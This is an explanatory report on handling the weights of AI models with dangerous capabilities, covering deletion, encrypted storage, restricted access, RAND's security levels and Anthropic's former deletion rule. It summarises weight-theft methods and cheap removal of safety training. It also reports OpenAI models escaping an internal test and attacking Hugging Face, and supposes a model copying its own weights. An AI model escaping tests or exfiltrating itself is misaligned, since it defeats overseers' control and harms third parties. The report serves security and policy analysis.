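# Deleting, storing or withholding AI model weights after a dangerous capability is found

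## What can be done with the weights of a dangerous model

Testing sometimes suggests that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. The developer then has to decide what to do with the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. It can publish the weights, delete them, store them securely without running the model, or keep running the model for many users or only a few. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both held models back in 2026. Each option guards against some dangers but not others, and publication and deletion can't be undone.

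### Weights and copies

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training, the expensive part of building a model, adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

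Running the finished model costs very little by comparison. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) found that someone who has the file needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. An attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

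Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, because most of the developer's control comes from owning the servers. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, restrict or cut off people who abuse it, improve the safeguards, and retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the company loses all these powers over a copy that somebody else holds. The copy does keep the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, but this training can be undone cheaply. Toh and Jain cite a team that did so for Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) goes further and says that enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make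 removing them more laborious.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer whose weights have leaked can still run its service and may not notice the leak. Nothing it later does to its own file affects the copy. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, run to terabytes, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which such a model leaked permanently; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, but a theft could have gone unnoticed.

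### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set such thresholds.

OpenAI's policy sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to novices (people with only basic relevant training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of creating a threat without a human. A High model needs security controls during development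 and safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Such promises are if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or further development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months.

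Under Y, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that kind of help, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions "should not deploy or even store" the model until it can. Not storing an existing model means deleting it. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic had a written promise in place to delete weights in some circumstances.

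Developers have had trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants would be more informative, but by the time one finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway. A developer in that position has good reason to prefer a reversible step, because the test result behind it may turn out to be wrong.

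Developers can also loosen or suspend their commitments. The Carnegie paper allows for escape clauses that let a developer stop complying if a rival with no such policy is close to building something more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic recast part of its plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress toward them.

### The options, from least to most reversible

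Publishing the weights is the hardest step to reverse. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, which makes it an open-weight model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated users can still get copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can offer a safer version, but nobody has to adopt it. Access to models ranges from company staff only to complete openness, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

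Releasing a model's weights openly has real benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals or law firms can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and speakers of small languages can adapt the model to their needs. Open weights can also help people defend against cyberattacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models while investigating an attack on its servers in 2026, because the guardrails on leading closed models blocked the investigation as if it were an attack.

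Deleting the weights is as irreversible as publishing them, because the developer can never again use the model or give anyone else access to it. The developer still has its data, its code and its engineers' knowledge, so it could train a similar model, though it would have to pay much of the cost again. It also has to delete every copy, including backups, and it can't delete a copy that has already been stolen. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, partly, it said, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". The promise also covers models put to significant internal use after that date, and it lasts for at least the company's lifetime.

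A developer can instead switch the model off and keep its weights in encrypted form. Taking a model out of use without deleting its weights is known as de-deployment. Encryption makes the file useless to anyone without the key, so the developer has to protect the key. A stored model is also easier to isolate than one in use. RAND observes that commercial models normally have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them, whereas an unused file can be kept on a machine with no network connection.

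The next option is to let only a few of the developer's own staff use the model. Most frontier models are already deployed internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies running their best models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A worried developer can keep a model at this stage and limit it to fewer users. According to RAND, most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so a company can give its staff an interface that answers queries and makes the weights hard to copy.

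A developer can also let vetted outsiders use the model through its servers without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain recommend this for the most capable systems, with proof of identity, a record of all use, and the power to revoke access. They want regulators or a standards body to set the tiers of access, which developers now set themselves.

General access with safeguards is what most people know from chatbots. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and watches for abuse. These safeguards have improved, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past them at a high rate. The developer can withdraw the service at any time, but users keep what they have already learned from the model.

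A developer can store a model's weights, use the model internally, give vetted users access to it, or offer general access. In all four cases the weights stay with the developer, which can later switch to another option. The options differ in how many people can use the model. Withholding means keeping a model, or only its weights, from some or all outside users, so a developer that offers a public chatbot but doesn't release its weights is also withholding.

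Deleting or locking away a model keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only until another developer releases a model that has it, which may happen within months. Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. In autumn 2026, CBS News reported a claim by the Chinese company Moonshot that its open-weight model Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

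### Theft, misuse and the model's own actions

A dangerous model can do harm if someone steals its weights. The thief may be an employee with access to the file or an outsider, from an amateur hacker to a state intelligence service. Either can remove the safeguards and run the model without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company.

Someone with permission to use the running model can also cause harm without copying the weights. A customer may find wording that gets around the model's refusals, which is called jailbreaking. An employee may do the same with fewer obstacles. The same engineer could commit theft by copying the file or misuse by asking the model for help with an attack.

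Security mitigations, such as encryption and tight control over who can read the file, address theft. Deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and request screening, address misuse. The main argument for planning the two separately is that securing the weights does not stop a customer from misusing the model, and a thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals. METR found deployment mitigations in all twelve policies it compared, and weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. RAND's study covers only theft and grades defences on five levels, by the strongest attacker each level should be likely to stop.

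Harm from the model's own actions during internal use doesn't fit neatly under either theft or misuse by customers. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, recounts how OpenAI models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had taken the weights, and no customer was behind the attack. The distinction from theft is less clear if a model can copy its own weights to outside machines. The AI company Magic lists that danger in its safety policy, with the hypothetical example of a model that pays for its copies with money from cybercrime.

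| Option | Someone takes the weights | A permitted user misuses the model | The model itself does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | Nothing left to steal: anyone can have a copy | No control over users, who can remove the safeguards | Depends on the precautions of whoever runs it |
| Deletion | Ends the threat if every copy goes; a copy already stolen survives | Ends it | Ends it |
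| Encrypted storage, model switched off | File remains a target, but a thief also needs the key | Ends it while the model is off | Ends it while the model is off |
| Internal use by a few staff, public access switched off | File remains open to theft | Ends misuse by customers; staff can still misuse the model | Remains |
| Access for vetted users | File remains open to theft | Fewer users, with known identities and revocable access | Remains |
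| General access with safeguards | File remains open to theft | Greatest exposure of the hosted options; rests on the safeguards | Remains |

Switching off public access stops misuse by customers at once, but the developer still holds the weights, which are worth as much to a thief as before. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that safety plans built around pre-release testing suit products whose dangers come from their buyers. Merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can also put the public at risk, METR wrote, and pre-release testing does little about theft. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk to cover a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which includes a model that the developer has switched off and kept.

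## RAND's five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

A developer that keeps the weights of a dangerous model needs to know how strong an attacker its defences can stop. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which describe attackers, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should be likely to stop an OC3 attacker.

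RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND intended the levels as guidance, not as rules, but companies now refer to them in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to follow RAND's recommendations once its models show dangerous abilities. The reviewers gave that developer zero for measurable security thresholds, because its policy had none. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which the company applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, also defines protection by the attackers it should stop.

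### Five kinds of attacker

RAND defines each operational capacity category by the resources behind a single operation. The resource figures are rough upper limits, and each category includes the abilities of the ones below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions.

| Capacity | People | Time and budget | Head start | Examples |
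|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months, $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or the insider's own access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
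| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | One year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years, $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The top few priorities of the most capable states |

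The figures describe a single operation, so the same intelligence agency can be an OC4 attacker to one company and an OC5 attacker to another. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A frontier model could well be worth the expense. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, points out that a thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training. A $10 million operation would cost far less than that.

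OC3 covers criminal groups outside the company that have money and skill, as well as disgruntled researchers inside it who have little of either. RAND grouped them because defending against each takes a similar investment, and SL3 combines the measures needed for both.

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the attacks its level is meant to stop, while at SL5 one could only plausibly claim that the system would stop most of them.

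### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors against real organisations.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, including "zero-days" that the software's maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks staff into giving access, cracks passwords or expands a limited login |
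| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software or reconstructs the model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, picks up signals leaking from equipment or reaches an isolated network |
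| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the machines in person, by methods from planting a device to military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Gets in through the company's equipment, outside code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants an employee, or puts pressure on the organisation |

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company may guard its main servers perfectly and still lose the model through a forgotten copy. Some attack methods are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

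Experts scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. For example, RAND (2024) wrote in its press release for the study that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 percent chance.

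RAND largely used these scores to assign defences to security levels, placing each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against those methods.

The scores for state attackers are the least certain. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND thinks the study may understate the threat, because the public rarely learns of the most advanced state operations and a state that already owns the necessary tools can reuse them at little cost.

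### What each level adds

Suppose a criminal group bribes a researcher at an AI company who can work with the company's best model. The group has ten skilled hackers, several months and up to $1 million, which makes it an OC3 attacker.

At SL1 the company follows ordinary good practice. It requires a second proof of identity at login, updates its software, logs access to sensitive files and encrypts the weights as best it can. This should stop a hobbyist who tries known flaws on many companies at once. It would hardly slow the bribed researcher, who might have the weights on a laptop. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to help AI companies reach the top level, said in her talk *Security* (2025) that some researchers still had weights on their laptops in May 2025.

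At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy and holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system. It guards its data centres, logs all sensitive actions and has outsiders review its security. A professional hacker who breaks into an employee's laptop will no longer find the weights there. The researcher, however, may have permission to read the file on the server. The logs might reveal who took it, but only after the group has its copy. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers considered at SL2, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

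The criminal group should fail at SL3. The company sharply cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who still can must use software that makes the file hard to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and staff and automated systems watch for unusual behaviour. The bribed researcher can still ask the model questions but can't simply download it. To steal the weights, the group would have to corrupt a second employee or break through the software. The company also has two independent layers of security in case one fails, and it hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, including by acting as a disloyal employee.

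RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the number must fall to the low tens to secure them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The copy-resistant software reduces this disagreement.

Now suppose an intelligence service is paying the researcher. It has 100 specialists and a stock of zero-days, so it may be able to defeat the software that stopped the criminals. SL4 therefore moves the most important protections into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Sending out a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about two and a half years if the hardware allows only 100 kilobits per second.

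This works even if nobody notices the theft in progress, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that it depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the system has to send. A limit of 100 kilobits a second allows roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second, which may be enough for a research team but not for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

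A thief may also try to hide pieces of the weights in what look like the model's normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check for this. The check is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so help a company move from SL3 to SL4.

Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, protects weights while the model is running. A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how such a system could protect the weights, users' data or both. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was valuable, though it wasn't ready for full commercial use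 in mid-2024.

SL4 also adds tests of employees' honesty, checks on investors and four independent layers of security. These measures should defeat most standard operations by intelligence services, including one that uses a bribed researcher.

SL5 is meant to protect a model that a leading state has made one of its top targets. Apart from the copies that serve users, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody has unsupervised access, and strict rules on moving data prevent anyone from taking large amounts out of the room. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable sources, and it has eight independent layers of security. It also has no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. Losing every copy of the key would therefore in effect delete the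 model.

### What the levels do not cover

The levels only address theft of weights, so a company at SL5 could still sell a service that helps a customer plan an attack. They also don't apply to published weights, which anyone can download.

The levels deal only partly with people who copy a model's abilities from its outputs. In distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is one of RAND's 38 attack methods, and at SL3 the company limits how many queries it accepts from the same credentials. But someone distilling a model receives the same kind of answers as any other customer, so much of the defence depends on who can open an account and whether the company notices bulk collection. The experts were also unsure how well many defences specific to AI would work.

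RAND concentrated on keeping weights secret, so its levels barely cover attackers who secretly alter a model or shut it down. A model that tried to copy itself to outside machines would face many of the same barriers as a spy. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat, but the first draft of their standard has no measures specifically for it.

### Where the laboratories stand

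Estimates of companies' security levels come largely from people with private knowledge of them. In May 2025 Thiergart gave a personal estimate, since the companies did not publish their levels. Thiergart thought that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, says they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). *Closing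 the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. If these estimates are right, a company that stores a dangerous model today can expect to keep it from most criminals but not from a determined state. Other developers may be less secure. Bengio and colleagues found that some had made no public commitments about security.

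A well-funded company still below SL3 has probably given other work priority. In 2024 RAND named several urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes against insider threats. Few companies had these measures in place, but RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific controls against 31 methods of attack and says a company could put them in place in six to 12 months.

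According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), stricter access and tighter handling of research data could delay new models while rivals press ahead. OpenAI responded to the *Financial Times* report by calling model security one of its main priorities. Anthropic said that defending against states would take more investment and cooperation with government, and it has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the laboratories to do much more.

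The companies have also begun to recruit from the intelligence services. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. This fits RAND's SL4 advice to have people on the security team who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. The main difficulty was running a model for users, because standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND called for new hardware that would guard the weights and restrict how they could be used. Some of the experts it consulted believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

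Two years later, a different team concluded in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that a company could use proven technology to build an SL5 facility for running a trained model. Their design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that can't readily change and tight restrictions on entry. RAND therefore recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general commercial use.

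The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants frontier laboratories to be able to train models and run experiments at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. In the task force's draft standard, published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only approved code runs in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

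That last rule may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The chips also fall short, because the protection of data in memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and chipmakers' security plans don't cover physical attacks. The draft urges companies to negotiate with chipmakers now, since new hardware features take years to develop. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

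*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists hardware protection for weights as a research need and calls defence against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a special effort, SL5 will probably come only after AI has automated much of AI research.

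SL5 is therefore out of reach for a laboratory that is still training and changing its models, and for an ordinary public chatbot. It seems much more achievable for a finished model in a specially built facility, although RAND's design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype. Storing an unused model offline is easier still, though the developer would need trustworthy guards, a secure building and a safe place for the key.

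### Why know-how is harder to lock up than a file

A rival doesn't have to steal a model if it can learn how to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed halved about every eight months.

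Many defences for weights depend on the file being large and in a known place. An insight may be a few lines of code or a sentence, so limiting outgoing data does nothing to prevent its theft. It can be spread across software, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Engineers often need to know a technique to use it, and outsiders can sometimes infer a method from how a finished product behaves.

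Confidential information has leaked from leading AI companies before. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories as before. Most come from the earlier list, and six apply specifically to insights, such as drawing information out of an employee in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or parties. They thought even OC1 attackers could use former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

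The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five kinds of attacker. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single person has all of it:

- **ISL1** adds a few basic protections to those for weights, such as software that detects intrusions.
- **ISL2** has teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- **ISL3** turns this into formal compartments with their own access lists, and the company screens new employees and monitors staff for suspicious behaviour.
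- **ISL4** separates the compartments with encryption. Staff face limits on foreign travel and remote work and have to report certain relationships.
- **ISL5** bars people from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It also ends remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

The last two levels would interfere with research, which often advances when people combine ideas from different areas. The experts accepted that strong protection would have significant drawbacks and that states pose a real threat, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks. A company that thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights than its insights can protect them at different levels, for instance SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights.

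Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can use it in one model after another, even if the dangerous model's weights are deleted.

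## Anthropic's promise to delete weights, 2024 to 2026

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to delete the weights of a dangerous model if it could not protect them well enough from theft. The promise was a single sentence in section 6.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It last appeared in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

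### Section 6.2 step by step

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if, for example, it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon. ASL-3 had a security standard to prevent theft by most attackers other than states and a deployment standard to prevent persistent misuse. Section 6.2 covered models that needed these protections before Anthropic could provide them.

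A model could fall under section 6.2 even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Anthropic had to make the case that a new model was well below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. So Anthropic might in principle have had to delete a harmless model.

Anthropic would first turn to interim measures, which had to give as much assurance as the ASL-3 standard but be quicker or simpler to set up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve these measures but then had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

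Anthropic might limit misuse by blocking some of the model's answers, passing questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. It might guard against theft by moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network, which should be easier to bring up to ASL-3 security than the whole company.

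Anthropic promised stronger restrictions if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough. To stop misuse, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until it could meet the deployment standard. To stop theft, it promised that "we will delete model weights." Anthropic expected to need either step only rarely. It also promised to pause the training of any equally capable new model until its security was ready.

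| Stage | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard |
| Interim measures | Block answers, use a weaker model for some subjects, monitor more closely | Keep the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network |
| Stronger restriction | Withdraw the model and offer a weaker one | Delete the weights |
| Way back | Redeploy after meeting the standard | Train the model again |

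Anthropic's sentence on deletion didn't specify who would give the order, how soon, which copies it would cover or who would check the result. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. Section 6.2 also dealt only with ASL-3. It gave no equivalent instructions for models that reached the policy's further thresholds and would need ASL-4 safeguards, including protection against theft by states.

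### Why the end points differ

Misuse requires a running model, so once Anthropic had withdrawn one, it could keep the weights while it improved its safeguards.

In version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic separated the risks of using a model from the risks of "merely possessing" one. Its main example of the latter was a model that, if stolen by a malicious person, could help produce weapons of mass destruction. A model can be stolen even if nobody is using it, so a company that cannot secure the file anywhere can only be sure of preventing theft by not having the file.

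Encrypted or isolated storage falls between withdrawal and deletion, and section 6.2 treated it as an interim measure. Anthropic therefore had to delete the weights only if it could not make even an isolated store secure enough. That should rarely happen to a well-funded company, since an unused model can stay offline. It might happen if spies had already entered the store, or if the company no longer trusted the people who held the keys. In practice, the promise was probably less strict than its wording suggested.

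### From an option in 2023 to a rule in 2024

In version 1.0, deletion was a possible response to an accident during training. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still about a factor of six below the level of concern, so that training would stop before the model became dangerous.

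If a model passed the next safety level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive and the head of information security, among others, would then meet to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete. Afterwards the company would investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy to make a repeat less likely.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 15 October 2024, made deletion a rule, in the same words as version 2.2. It also changed the test from how dangerous the model was, which executives were to judge under the 2023 policy, to whether Anthropic could protect it. On paper, the executives could no longer decide to keep an unprotected model, but they still decided whether the interim measures were good enough.

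Anthropic could also change the rule before it applied. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as the company published the new version before it took effect. Anthropic could also lower its required protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

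A company can also avoid deletion by narrowing the standard it has to meet. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard to exclude employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. Whatever the reason, such a change makes the standard easier to meet and deletion less likely.

Anthropic has reported no use of the deletion rule. It applied ASL-3 protections to the relevant models from May 2025 and later wrote that it had done so at reasonable cost, so the condition for deletion probably never arose. The company's public log of the policy includes small failures, such as a round of tests that finished three days late, but contains no record of a deleted model. This is good evidence that Anthropic deleted no released models, but weaker evidence about unreleased ones, because the company expected to share test details on those with the US government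 instead of the public.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting every copy of a model's weights ends the risk that someone will steal them from the company, but finding every copy may be hard. Cloud companies that offer the model may hold the weights on their own systems, and a developer that sells fine-tuning also stores altered versions for its customers. Version 2.2 had rules on the number of copies on Anthropic's networks and the security of partners' systems, which would at least have helped the company list the copies.

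During training, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of training, even before it had learned to refuse requests, or if further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training would make it dangerous. By that definition, a company that deletes the finished model but keeps the checkpoints has removed little of the danger.

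A model's capabilities could also leak through its saved answers, because someone could use them to train a second model by distillation. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, including those from internal use. The logs would help staff investigate an emergency, but someone could also steal them. Text logs can be far smaller than model weights, so limits on outgoing data protect them less.

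Most of those logs would be harmless. The most dangerous ones would probably come from the company's safety tests, since Anthropic promised to test models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Records of those tests may contain the instructions the company is trying to keep from spreading. A developer that deletes a model for safety reasons would need to delete such records too, or guard them as carefully as it guarded the weights.

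The training recipe would also survive deletion of the weights. It includes the data, the methods and the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training begins. Anthropic, or a rival that stole the recipe, could use it to train a replacement. In 2023 Anthropic promised to limit access to its methods and hyperparameters to people who needed them, partly to prevent the spread of dangerous models.

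Besides the cost of retraining, deletion would mean losing the model's useful applications. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the example of vetted cancer researchers who might need the same biological abilities that make a model dangerous. The company also thought that some powerful models might help prevent catastrophes.

Deleting the weights would prevent researchers from finding out how the dangerous ability arose, using the model to test safeguards for its successors, or rechecking the result that led to the deletion. In 2023 Anthropic's first step after a warning, if its protections weren't ready, was to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. That check is possible only while the model exists. Anthropic's 2025 promise to preserve the weights of released models also conflicted with the deletion rule while both were in force.

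### Deleting against storing: an illustrative calculation

The case for deletion depends heavily on how long a stolen copy would remain dangerous. Suppose a stored model has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year. The chance that it is stolen within five years is then about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

Now suppose that other developers match the model after nine months, and that anyone who wanted to misuse the ability could then get it elsewhere. A thief would then gain little from the old file, so only a theft in the first nine months (0.75 years) would matter. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^0.75, or about 4 percent.

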